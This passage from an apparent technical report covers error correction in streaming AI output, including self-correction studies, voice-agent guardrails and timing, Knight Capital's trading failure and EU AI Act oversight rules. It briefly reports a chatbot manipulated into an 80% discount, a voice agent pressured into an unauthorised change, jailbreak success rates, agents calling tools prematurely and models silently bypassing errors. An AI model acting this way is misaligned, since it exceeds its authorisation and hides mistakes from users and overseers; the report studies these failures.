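At each update, every word of the old caption from the first change onwards counts as deleted. The second caption keeps only "We" from the first, which deletes three words, and the third again keeps only "We", which deletes four. That makes seven deleted words, and the final caption has seven words, so the normalized erasure is 7/7 = 1. If updates only add words to the end of a caption, its erasure is 0.

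The measure does not account for meaning. Changing "We accepted the proposal" to "We rejected the proposal" deletes three words, and so does changing "We debated the proposal" to "We discussed the proposal". Only the first change matters to someone deciding how to respond.

Re-translation can produce a final text about as accurate as a translation of the complete speech, according to *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?* (2024), but readers have to find and reread the words that changed. A system that only adds words spares them this effort but cannot correct a wrong word.

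*ReSCUE* (2026), which translates sign-language video into text, uses re-translation with two techniques to reduce flicker. One is a mask that hides the end of each provisional translation, where changes are most likely. With a mask of two words, the audience in the example would see "We have", then "We discussed the", then the full sentence, and erasure would fall from 7/7 to 3/7. A mask of four words would reduce erasure to zero, but the audience would see only "We" until the speaker finished.

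The other technique makes the model more likely to repeat the words of the previous caption:

adjusted probability = (1 − β) × original probability + β, if the word is the same as before

For any other word, the second β is left out. Suppose the previous caption had "discussed", and the model now gives "rejected" a probability of 0.6 and "discussed" 0.3. With β = 0.2, "rejected" scores 0.48 and "discussed" 0.44, so the caption changes to the right verb. With β = 0.3, they score 0.42 and 0.51, and the wrong verb stays. A longer mask and a stronger bias both make captions steadier, but the mask adds delay and the bias reduces accuracy.

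Some developers avoid visible revisions altogether. The 2026 simultaneous translation task at IWSLT, a speech-translation conference, allows re-translation, but *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes an entry that only adds words, because flicker could disrupt people reading along. The system keeps its revisions hidden by transcribing the latest speech repeatedly and committing to words once successive transcripts agree on them.

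*Do LLMs Need Architectural Changes for Simultaneous Speech Translation?* (2026) trains a model to write partial translations that it can extend without changing them. A translation from German might begin "As for the proposal, yesterday in committee" and continue with either "we accepted it" or "we rejected it". Skilled interpreters do the same when they adapt a sentence they have already begun.

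Revising a caption corrects the error only for people who see the new version. A delegate who reads "accepted", looks down and starts drafting a reply may miss the change. A program that acts on the first version would miss it too, so when software uses the captions, it is safer to only add text and never revise it.

### Whether a model can catch its own error midway

A language model can also correct itself while writing, as speakers do. It generates each token from all the text so far, so an error in its first sentence is part of its input for the second. It may then correct the error or build on it.

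Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how well models correct the same error in their own text and in a user's message. In one version of a simple test, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the experimenter makes the model's answer begin "The answer is 3". In the other version, the user's message contains the wrong answer. The three datasets range from trivial questions like this to multi-step mathematics, and contain 2,047 errors. Tsui defines the blind spot as

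blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own / success rate when it is the user's)

Fourteen open models that don't reason before answering failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's message. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrects 80 out of 100 errors in a user's message corrects only about 28 of the same errors in its own text.

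Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Most examples in ordinary training sets contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, where negative means they corrected their own errors more often than a user's. Training an ordinary model further on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

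Tsui planted these errors, however, and models are much worse at recognising errors they made themselves. When he presented models' own uncorrected errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Interpreters similarly catch their slips of the tongue more often than their misunderstandings. A planted error resembles a slip because it conflicts with what the model would otherwise have written, while a model's own error is often more like a misunderstanding.

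In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found that labels alone can change how models treat an error. They took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and presented it, word for word, as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. This increased how often the model openly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 experiments. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, never rejected wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning but rejected it 87% of the time when it was labeled as a memory entry. Each experiment had only 30 cases, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain.

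The models had often worked out the right answer anyway without mentioning the wrong claim, so the new labels made more errors visible but did not make the final answers more accurate. This silent correction is good enough for a user who sees only the final answer, but someone reading a stream has already seen the wrong claim and isn't told to disregard it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often this happens. They took problems that Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, had solved correctly, changed one step in its written reasoning and had the model continue from there. They then sorted 21,238 continuations by what happened to the error.

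| Type of problem | Original accuracy | Silently bypassed | Openly corrected | Carried into the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the mathematics problems, the model nearly always reached the right answer but almost never mentioned the wrong step. On the hard problems, it followed the error to a wrong answer in four out of ten cases. Open correction is probably even rarer than the table's figures, because two people who checked a sample of 500 cases classed many of the supposed corrections as silent bypasses. A reasoning model in the same study carried errors forward less often.

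Models that reason before answering can do much of their correcting before the reader sees anything. Like a hold, this hidden reasoning uses up the latency budget. At 40 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning take 5 seconds, which may be acceptable in a written chat but is too long for a live caption.

Researchers are also trying to make corrections more explicit and better targeted. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to identify an error in one written step and replace it in the next. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a signal inside the model predicts which of its errors it can correct, even when its behaviour does not. If that signal can be read quickly enough, a company could use it to decide which sentences to hold for further checking.

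A different approach has one model correct another. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a very small model writes the first words of an answer immediately, and a larger model in the cloud continues from them. When the small model starts with something false, the larger model by default writes one sentence beginning with "Correction:" before continuing. The developers also offer a gentler version that works the correction into the conversation and one that makes a joke of it. The explicit correction would best serve a customer who has already read "60 days".

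## Voice agents that speak and act during a conversation

A voice agent cannot replace words the caller has already heard, the way software can replace a caption on a screen. It also acts while it talks. It can look up an order, book a flight or issue a refund while the caller is still speaking and may be about to change the request.

### How a full-duplex agent works

The traditional voice agent is a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Each program waits for the previous one, and the chain usually treats a silence as the end of the caller's turn.

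A full-duplex agent keeps listening while it speaks. OpenAI brought this ability to ChatGPT in July 2026 with a model called GPT-Live (Sweezy, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*). Other companies could build on the model from September, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes one way to build a voice agent. One model follows the incoming sound and predicts whether the agent should keep listening, start speaking, stop or resume. A second model writes the reply as text, and a third component converts it to speech. The agent can call a tool (a function in other software) and talk about its progress while the tool runs.

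OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains that the model outputs the name of a function and the details that function needs, such as an order number. The deploying company's own program then runs the function and sends back the result. That program can hold a refund for review however fast the agent is talking.

Speech is harder to hold back for review, especially when a model produces sound directly. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends the traditional chain of programs for work that needs many approvals, because the company running the agent can check the text and synthesise only an approved answer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, add that the text passing between the programs makes errors easier to locate. But the chain adds delay and loses the caller's tone of voice.

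Some agents combine the two approaches by talking directly and handing longer jobs to a slower model. Alibaba tested this with an earlier Qwen model on 134 simulated in-car tasks. The voice model alone completed 72% of them, and handing over every task raised this to 81%. Handing over only the longer tasks raised it to 91% and kept the delay on short tasks to 1.6 seconds instead of 4.3. The long tasks took around 40 seconds, so a one-second check on their actions would have added little to the wait.

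### How long a check can take

In ordinary conversation, people leave about 0.2 seconds between turns, and a silence of more than a second starts to sound like a connection problem. The simulated callers in the τ-Voice benchmark wait for one second of silence before they speak, so an agent that pauses longer than that mid-answer may be interrupted.

The latency budget of 1.2 seconds assumed earlier, less 0.1 for transmission, leaves the agent 1.1 seconds to produce its first sound and check it. Several published delays show how much of that time remains. The first three come from *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a survey of 136 works.

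| System | Delay before speech | Left for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi, a full-duplex model without tools | 0.20 seconds | 0.90 seconds |
| NemotronLabs VoiceChat, full-duplex with tools | 0.45 to 0.48 seconds | about 0.6 seconds |
| A streaming chain built for businesses | 0.76 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| OpenAI's model in τ-Voice | 0.90 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| GPT-Realtime-2 in Alibaba's tests | 1.80 seconds | none |
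| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime in Alibaba's tests | 1.92 seconds | none |

These figures are not a valid ranking of the systems, because the tests differed and the reports on Moshi and NemotronLabs VoiceChat don't give the exact start and end points of the timing.

The classifiers that check streamed text need less than 0.04 seconds per decision, which fits easily within the time available in the first four rows. But a classifier can't check a claim until the model has written it. If the model writes 30 words a second, a 12-word opening sentence takes 0.4 seconds, which fits only the first two rows. Later sentences add no delay, because the model writes them during the almost 5 seconds the caller spends listening to the first one.

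Looking up the returns policy with a second language model could take a second, which is too long for any row in the table. The agent can cover that time with a filler phrase. GPT-Realtime-2, for example, can open with a phrase such as "one moment while I look into it", which takes nearly 3 seconds to say. Nobody needs to check this phrase first, because it contains no claim about returns. "I'm refunding that now" would also fill the silence, but it commits the agent to a refund that may not happen. Alibaba penalised premature promises like this in training.

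Agents can also gain time by predicting when the caller will finish and preparing a reply in advance. Negi and colleagues cite a system that saved an average of 0.5 seconds this way but used 28% more speculative computation. A company could use the half-second for a check. Drafting a reply early is harmless because the agent can discard it, but starting a payment early is not, because the agent has then already acted.

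### Cutting off the agent's speech

OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide to its software kit, describes guardrails that check the transcript of the agent's reply while the model produces it. By default, a guardrail runs every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete. If it finds a violation, the software cuts off the reply. The text is usually generated before the matching audio plays, so the cutoff often happens before the caller hears the offending words.

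How much the caller hears before the first guardrail result depends on that head start. A hundred characters is about 17 words, or 7 seconds of speech. Suppose the model writes 30 words a second, speech starts immediately, and the guardrail takes 0.3 seconds. With a check every 100 characters, the first result arrives after about 0.9 seconds, when the caller has heard two words. With a check every 500 characters, it arrives after 3.1 seconds and eight words. If the text came no faster than the speech, the caller would hear about 18 words before the first result, even with a check every 100 characters.

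In the fast case, the guardrail can catch almost anything except the opening of a spoken answer, which is often the part that matters. When the answer is no, a caller who asks "Can I still return these?" and hears "Yes, absolutely" has already been told the wrong thing. Opening with a harmless phrase would protect against this, and so would holding the first sentence until the guardrail has checked it.

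The guardrail usually stops the agent mid-sentence, which leaves the caller without an explanation. OpenAI's kit therefore gives the model the reason the guardrail tripped, so that the model can correct itself.

A reviewer may find it hard to establish afterwards what the caller heard. On phone and browser calls, OpenAI's server tracks how much audio it has played and, when a caller interrupts, deletes the unplayed part from the model's record of the conversation. On other connections, the deploying company's program has to do this. The server can't match words precisely to audio, so it provides no transcript of an interrupted reply. A reviewer needs a recording to find out whether the caller heard "sixty", but the kit's local history leaves out audio unless a developer turns it on.

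Callers can also stop the agent by talking over it. In Alibaba's tests, GPT-Realtime-2 fell silent 0.38 seconds after an interruption and Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime after 1.12 seconds. At 2.5 words a second, that is about one more word for GPT-Realtime-2 and three for Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime.

Silencing the agent does not cancel what it is doing. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* treats stopping the speech and cancelling the task as separate events, and cancelling requires its own command and a confirmation from the program doing the work. OpenAI warns that an agent can't process new requests while a tool runs, so a caller who says "no, wait" during a refund may be too late, even though the agent was listening a second earlier.

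For actions, the kit lets a developer mark a tool as needing approval, and the software then waits for a decision before running it. OpenAI's sample code sends refund requests, along with the conversation so far, to a separate agent that evaluates them. If that second agent had access to the returns policy, it could have rejected the refund on the 45-day-old boots while the first agent kept talking.

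Some companies also check the caller's words. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes software that examines the transcript of each turn before the model answers. This check might have helped the British business whose customer talked a chatbot into an 80% discount. But it delays every turn, and OpenAI describes such transcripts as only a rough guide to how its model interpreted the speech, because the model works from the audio. It also would not have caught the wrong 60-day limit, because the caller said nothing wrong.

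### Acting before the caller has finished

People often correct themselves mid-request. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how voice agents handle this. It uses 100 recordings from 12 people, including native English speakers and speakers with Korean and Russian backgrounds. Most speakers used built-in microphones. The recordings contain fillers, pauses, hesitations, false starts and self-corrections.

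The requests covered travel, finance, housing and online shopping. Easy ones needed one tool call, and hard ones needed several calls with conflicting constraints. The tools were simulated and returned results instantly, so the delays came from the agents and their connections. To pass, an agent had to call exactly the expected tools with every detail correct.

Five of the six systems worked directly with speech. The sixth chained together OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, the language model GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser.

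| System | Requests passed | Passed with a self-correction | First tool call | Answer | Spoke too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 3.9 s | 6.9 s | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 2.2 s | 4.3 s | 19.2% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 4.6 s | 7.3 s | 14.1% |
| Chain | 45% | 18% | 3.2 s | 10.1 s | 33.0% |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 0.6 s | 6.7 s | 25.5% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 6.0 s | 8.4 s | 47.9% |

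The times are averages, measured from the end of the request. An agent spoke too early if it started before the user had finished.

In one recording, the speaker asked about flights to Rome on June 1, then changed the city to Milan and the date to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called the search tool 2.3 seconds before the speaker finished, and searched for Rome. GPT-Realtime waited until 2.6 seconds after the speaker finished and searched correctly. The chain also waited, but it searched for Rome because its recogniser had finalised the text before the correction arrived, so the language model never received the change.

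Grok made 42% of its calls before the user had finished, against 11% for GPT-Realtime, but its answers came only 0.2 seconds sooner on average. Ultravox opened 88% of its replies with a filler, often talking over the end of the user's request. Fillers don't have to cause interruptions. When Alibaba later ran the benchmark, GPT-Realtime-2 used a filler every time but spoke too early in only 10% of cases.

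Gemini Live 3.1 said nothing in 22 of the 100 scenarios, but still called tools in 86% of those. A real caller who heard nothing would probably repeat the request, and the agent might then make the same change twice. A guardrail that checked only the agent's speech would have missed these tool calls.

The scores for self-corrections are based on few recordings. Lin and colleagues mention 21 such scenarios, but their percentages match counts out of 17. If 17 is the right total, GPT-Realtime passed 10, Gemini Live 2.5 passed 8 and the chain passed 3. The gap between the first two is too small to rank them, but the chain's weakness is clearer and has a known cause.

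The pass mark also treats all premature calls alike. An agent that searched for Rome and then for Milan would fail just like one that booked a ticket to Rome, though only the booking would cost the customer money. Xu and colleagues use the term commitment boundary for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes a plan, a stored fact or an executable request. Companies could set this boundary separately for each tool. Searches could start while the caller is talking, while anything that changes a booking or moves money could wait until the caller has finished and the agent has checked the details against the complete request.

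Newer models do not pass more often. In Alibaba's tests, GPT-Realtime-2 passed 56% of the requests, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime 54% and SeedDuplex 60%. All three chose the right tools more reliably than the April systems, scoring 94% to 98%, but they scored only 63% to 73% on getting the details right. A monitor that approves a call because the tool is appropriate will therefore miss many errors.

### Whole calls on a noisy line

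The 278 tasks in τ-Voice are complete customer-service calls with simulated callers, covering shopping, flights and telephone accounts. This makes it possible to see how an error early in a call affects the rest, which a single recorded request can't show. The benchmark checks the final state of the database.

Ray and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed 85% of these tasks when working in text. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% of them with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. The 67% mentioned earlier dates from April, a month after the paper. Reviewers attributed 79% to 90% of the failures they examined to the agents and the rest to the simulated callers.

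Part of the gap comes from mishearing. An agent that gets a caller's name wrong can't find the account, and every later step fails. The developers told the agents to ask callers to give names and order numbers letter by letter. Accents hurt performance the most overall. They lowered it by 38% for xAI's agent but hardly at all for Google's.

The agents also had trouble recognising whether someone was speaking to them. OpenAI's agent responded every time it should have, but scored only 6% on ignoring sounds that called for no response, such as coughs and remarks to someone else in the room. On a related test, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime answered background speech 13% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-Realtime-2. If an agent asks for permission to make a payment and takes a "yes" from the television as consent, it will make a payment the user hasn't approved.

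### What safety tests of a voice model cover

Alibaba tested Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime with automated, multi-turn attacks meant to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded in 26% of 200 Chinese sessions and 23.5% of 200 English ones, down from 80.5% and 63.5% for the previous version. They succeeded more often against GPT-Realtime-2, at 42% and 30%. When five people attacked the models in 50 sessions and adapted to the replies, GPT-Realtime-2 did slightly better, behaving safely in 96% of sessions to Qwen's 92%, a difference of two sessions. The human test is too small to rank the models, but it suggests that the automated attacks aren't enough to rank them either.

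Most of these tests used spoken input and judged the model's written reply. They show whether the model would produce a harmful answer, but not how much of it a caller would hear before a guardrail cut off the audio. Alibaba also acknowledges that it has not had people attack the model on a large scale or tested it on long tasks with real actions, and that its tests of full-duplex behaviour need more real recordings.

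The company points out that the results don't measure whether the surrounding software blocks an unauthorised action. Its training rewarded the model for confirming details before changing a record and for reporting progress truthfully. A model that has learned to ask permission may still fail to ask, so the payment system itself has to enforce the permission requirement. Negi and colleagues describe another benchmark, SpeechGym, in which an insistent caller got an agent to make an unauthorised change.

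Of the 91 evaluations that Negi and colleagues examined, only 13 checked the actions an agent had executed or their effect on an outside system. Choosing the right tool is weak evidence of success. For example, NemotronLabs VoiceChat scored 82.5% on tool selection but got the entire set of calls right only 33% of the time.

### Machine interpreters that speak

Speech-to-speech translation most closely matches the work of human interpreters. OpenAI's live translation model, GPT-Realtime-Translate, can speak 13 languages, and Deutsche Telekom is testing it for customer support.

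OpenAI gives no figure for the model's lag, so readers can't compare it with the 3 seconds typical of human interpreters. It does publish an accuracy result from one customer, BolnaAI, which builds voice agents for India. In Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, BolnaAI measured a word error rate 12.5% lower than that of any other model it tested. For example, if a rival got 8 words in 100 wrong, OpenAI's model would get 7 wrong. Word error rate counts every wrong word equally, so it is a poor guide to how often listeners would be misled.

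Recognition tests give a rough idea of how often such software mishears. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime, which is not an interpreting system, gets about 4 words in 100 wrong on average across 14 languages, less than half its predecessor's rate. At the pace of the European Parliament speeches, that would be six misheard words a minute. Most would do no harm, but the software would have no more basis for detecting them than a human interpreter has after mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty".

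OpenAI's announcement does not describe a way for GPT-Realtime-Translate to correct a translation it has already spoken. A speaking system could revise its translation silently, much as caption software revises text on the screen. It could then compare each new version with what it has already said and correct itself aloud only if the meaning has changed. A short correction such as "rejected, not accepted" would add a little over a second to its lag.

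Listeners would also need to know whose mistake it was. If the translated voice says "sorry, rejected", they may think the politician misspoke. American court interpreters put their own corrections on the record, and a translation system could mark its corrections with an opening phrase or a different voice.

### Correcting a mistake aloud

A voice agent in a two-way conversation has more options, because it can ask the caller a question. The fastest way for it to correct a mistake is to interrupt itself. If a guardrail with access to the returns policy stops the agent after "You have sixty", the agent can continue with "sorry, thirty days", as people do when they correct themselves.

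A later correction has to name the mistake, for example "I said earlier that you had sixty days, but the limit is thirty." That sentence takes about 6 seconds to say, but a correction like this is the only way to fix the mistake aloud when checking a sentence takes longer than saying it.

The agent can read the details back before it acts. Asking "That's 180 dollars to the card ending 4471, is that right?" takes about 5 seconds, plus the caller's reply. This is worth the delay for a payment, since the newest models so often get details wrong on disfluent requests, but callers would soon tire of it for searches. As with the boots, reading details back won't catch a wrong returns policy.

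Read-backs can also be interrupted. In a sample call from τ-Voice, the agent began "To confirm, you want to exchange the puzzle", and the caller said "Give me a moment" to someone else. The agent abandoned its sentence and replied "Sure, take your time". After such an interruption, an agent that is about to change an order should restart the read-back and not count the unfinished one as confirmation.

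Callers who notice an error have to get the agent's attention. In Alibaba's tests of interruptions, four recent models responded to the caller 68% to 88% of the time. In 13% of cases, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime went back to what it had been saying. After responding, the agent must also change the order or booking. Negi and colleagues examined the published reports on three voice systems in detail and found no measurement of whether the task was in the right state after an interruption.

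There is much less evidence on whether callers take in an agent's corrections. The simulated callers in τ-Voice receive the agent's words as text, so they can't mishear a number or miss a quick "sorry". Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 uses recordings of real voices, which can't show whether a caller would object to a read-back. Tojo could act on a monitor's correction at the Tokyo trial, but as a defendant he had strong reason to listen closely. A customer who is cooking dinner may say "yes" to a read-back without checking it. A company could measure this in its own calls by finding read-backs that contained an error and counting how many callers objected.

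## Automated trading: limits, alerts, kill switches and cancelled trades

A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a voice agent takes to say one sentence, and each order can become a binding trade within milliseconds, so nobody can approve them one at a time. Financial regulators have been writing rules for these programs for more than fifteen years. The rules cover holding orders back, stopping programs and repairing the effects of bad trades. A failure at one American broker in 2012 shows why many of these requirements make sense.

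### How Knight Capital lost 460 million dollars

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, investigated Knight's failure of August 1, 2012, and described it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller ones (child orders) and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for retail investors that morning, so Knight had written new code for the router. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

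Starting on July 27, staff copied the new code to the router's servers in stages. A technician missed one of the eight, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg.

Power Peg had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier step in the router's code and didn't test Power Peg again. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as filled, but the router never received that information.

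In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

### Forty-five minutes of deciding

Knight could have prevented this before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

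When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. They couldn't quickly tell where these positions came from because the account also held positions from other sources. Their monitoring program sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know the limits already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as a monitor does when it has only enough capacity for the average load.

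Staff then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, so more incoming orders triggered it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Detection is often the longest delay in the formula for outputs that escape before a stop, as it was in the data leak at Meta. At Knight, people noticed the strange positions almost immediately but spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. The router made about 1,480 trades a second on average, so disconnecting it after two minutes would have limited the total to about 178,000 trades instead of 4 million. If the loss grew evenly, it would have been about 20 million dollars by then.

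An automatic limit would have been faster still. The account had a $2 million position limit, and Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

### Limits on orders before they leave

The law already required such a connection. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which began to apply in July 2011. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block duplicate orders and orders with a clearly wrong price or size.

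The chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders came before the router, which created the error. The router had a control that kept prices within 9.5% of the market, but it did not cover orders for the day's first auction that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. A check is safest after the last program that can change an action. The check that saved the British business from its chatbot's 80% discount was in the right place because the ordering system ran it rather than the chatbot.

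A size limit on each child order would not have helped either. The average trade was for about 100 shares, which is ordinary. Only the number of trades was abnormal, at nearly 19,000 for each customer order.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires trading firms to control their total activity as well as single orders. Firms must block orders priced outside a set range, called a price collar, and orders of unusually large value or volume. They must also cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. An execution throttle must count how often a trading strategy runs and disable it after a preset number of runs, until a designated employee turns it back on.

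ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) tells firms to check each child order and also compare the running total with the parent order. The EU markets regulator's second check, which Knight's eighth server lacked, is meant to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

The briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. Traders can't override a hard block or get around it by splitting an order, and changing its limits should involve the risk and compliance staff. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may then go ahead. ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as re-entering the order's details. Companies whose voice agents read payment details back could similarly ask the caller to repeat the amount.

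ESMA's guidance is not binding. It followed a 2024 review prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Regulators found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust. The UK kept the EU regulation after Brexit, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed a sample of trading firms in 2025. CMS's *FCA*, a law firm's summary of that review, reports that most firms understood their obligations but varied significantly in how well they met them.

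The rules have hardly changed. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation) (Organisational Requirements) Instrument 2025* (2025) changed only the wording on firms' annual self-assessments. In the United States, the SEC asked for comments on continuing the record-keeping under Rule 15c3-5 without new costs or deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

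### Five seconds to raise an alert

Some faulty orders will pass every limit, so European firms must also monitor their algorithms in real time. Both the trader in charge and a risk team that doesn't report to the trader must do this. Under the 2016 regulation, their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. A parallel EU regulation sets the same deadline for exchanges.

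Knight's router made about 7,400 trades in an average five seconds. The European time limit also covers only the alert. The firm must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", and the regulation's preamble allows for what is reasonable in terms of efficiency and expense. The law therefore sets no fixed deadline for the human response, which took up most of the time at Knight.

The regulation also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. To cancel selectively, staff need to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, and the regulation requires firms to be able to identify them. Knight's staff could not trace its positions to their source. But a kill function cannot undo a trade. If Knight had used one at 9:40, it would have cancelled the orders still waiting but none of the roughly 890,000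 trades already made.

Stopping an algorithm can also cause losses. Suppose an algorithm has bought $10 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect the firm against a fall in price. If someone stops it before it sells the futures and the market drops 3%, the firm loses $300,000 that the futures would have offset. European firms must therefore be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must have a plan for managing the positions it leaves behind. They must test these arrangements every year.

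Exchanges can stop trading for everyone. Since 2013, American exchanges have kept the price of each stock within a moving band, which for most large companies is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Such bands would have contained only part of Knight's error. The SEC found 75 stocks in which Knight made more than a fifth of the trades and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. In many of the other stocks Knight traded by mistake, the price may never have reached the edge of a band.

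### Why most of Knight's trades stood

Once a trade has gone through, the firm can ask the exchange to cancel it as "clearly erroneous". Under the American exchanges' rules in 2012, a firm normally had 30 minutes to ask. The exchange then compared the price of the trade with a reference price, usually the last price before the error.

| Extent of the error | Minimum distance from the reference price |
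|---|---|
| Up to 4 stocks, price up to 25 dollars | 10% |
| Up to 4 stocks, price over 25 and up to 50 dollars | 5% |
| Up to 4 stocks, price over 50 dollars | 3% |
| 5 to 19 stocks | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks | 30% |

The exchanges' rules made trades harder to cancel when an error affected many stocks. Knight's error affected 154, so the 30% threshold applied. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks whose prices had moved that far, and the rest stood. If Knight had made the same mistake in a single 20-dollar stock, a trade 12% away from the reference price would have qualified for cancellation.

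The rules depended on the price of a trade, not on whether the firm had meant to make it, which protects the people on the other side. Suppose a pension fund sold 10,000 shares to Knight at 10.60 dollars, slightly above the usual 10 dollars, and spent the money on another company's shares. If the exchange cancelled the sale that afternoon, the fund would own both sets of shares and have to repay 106,000 dollars, like the caller who spent a mistaken refund on another pair of boots. Cancelling more trades puts more people in this position, which is a good reason to set a higher threshold for cancellation when an error is widespread.

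Knight had to repair most of the damage with compensating actions, selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold short. These trades closed the positions but did not recover the lost money. They also did not reverse the gains or losses of other investors who had traded at distorted prices during the 45 minutes.

Price bands have since reduced the need to cancel trades, because trades far from the current price now seldom go through.

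### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is looser than the EU's trading rules. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

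Article 14 sets no time limit for noticing a problem or stopping the system. A button that stops a system in a tenth of a second would satisfy the wording about stopping even if nobody noticed the problem for a day. A regulator could still object that such oversight isn't effective, but the provider would have no specific time limit to design for.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out, because the high-risk category includes both software that ranks job applicants and software that helps run power grids. An employer can usually wait a day for someone to review a ranking, but five seconds may be too long for a grid. Technical standards for each use could set suitable times more easily than one article could.

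Article 14 does require a hold in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these obligations applies yet. Under amendments the European Union adopted in 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by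 August 2, 2030.

According to ESMA, AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the act, although the list of high-risk uses is open to review every year. The duty under Article 14 therefore does not apply to AI trading systems, though they do have a legal time limit for alerts. High-risk systems will have the Article 14 duty, but no such time limit. The shoe retailer's phone agent would probably have neither, since ordinary customer service is not on the high-risk list.

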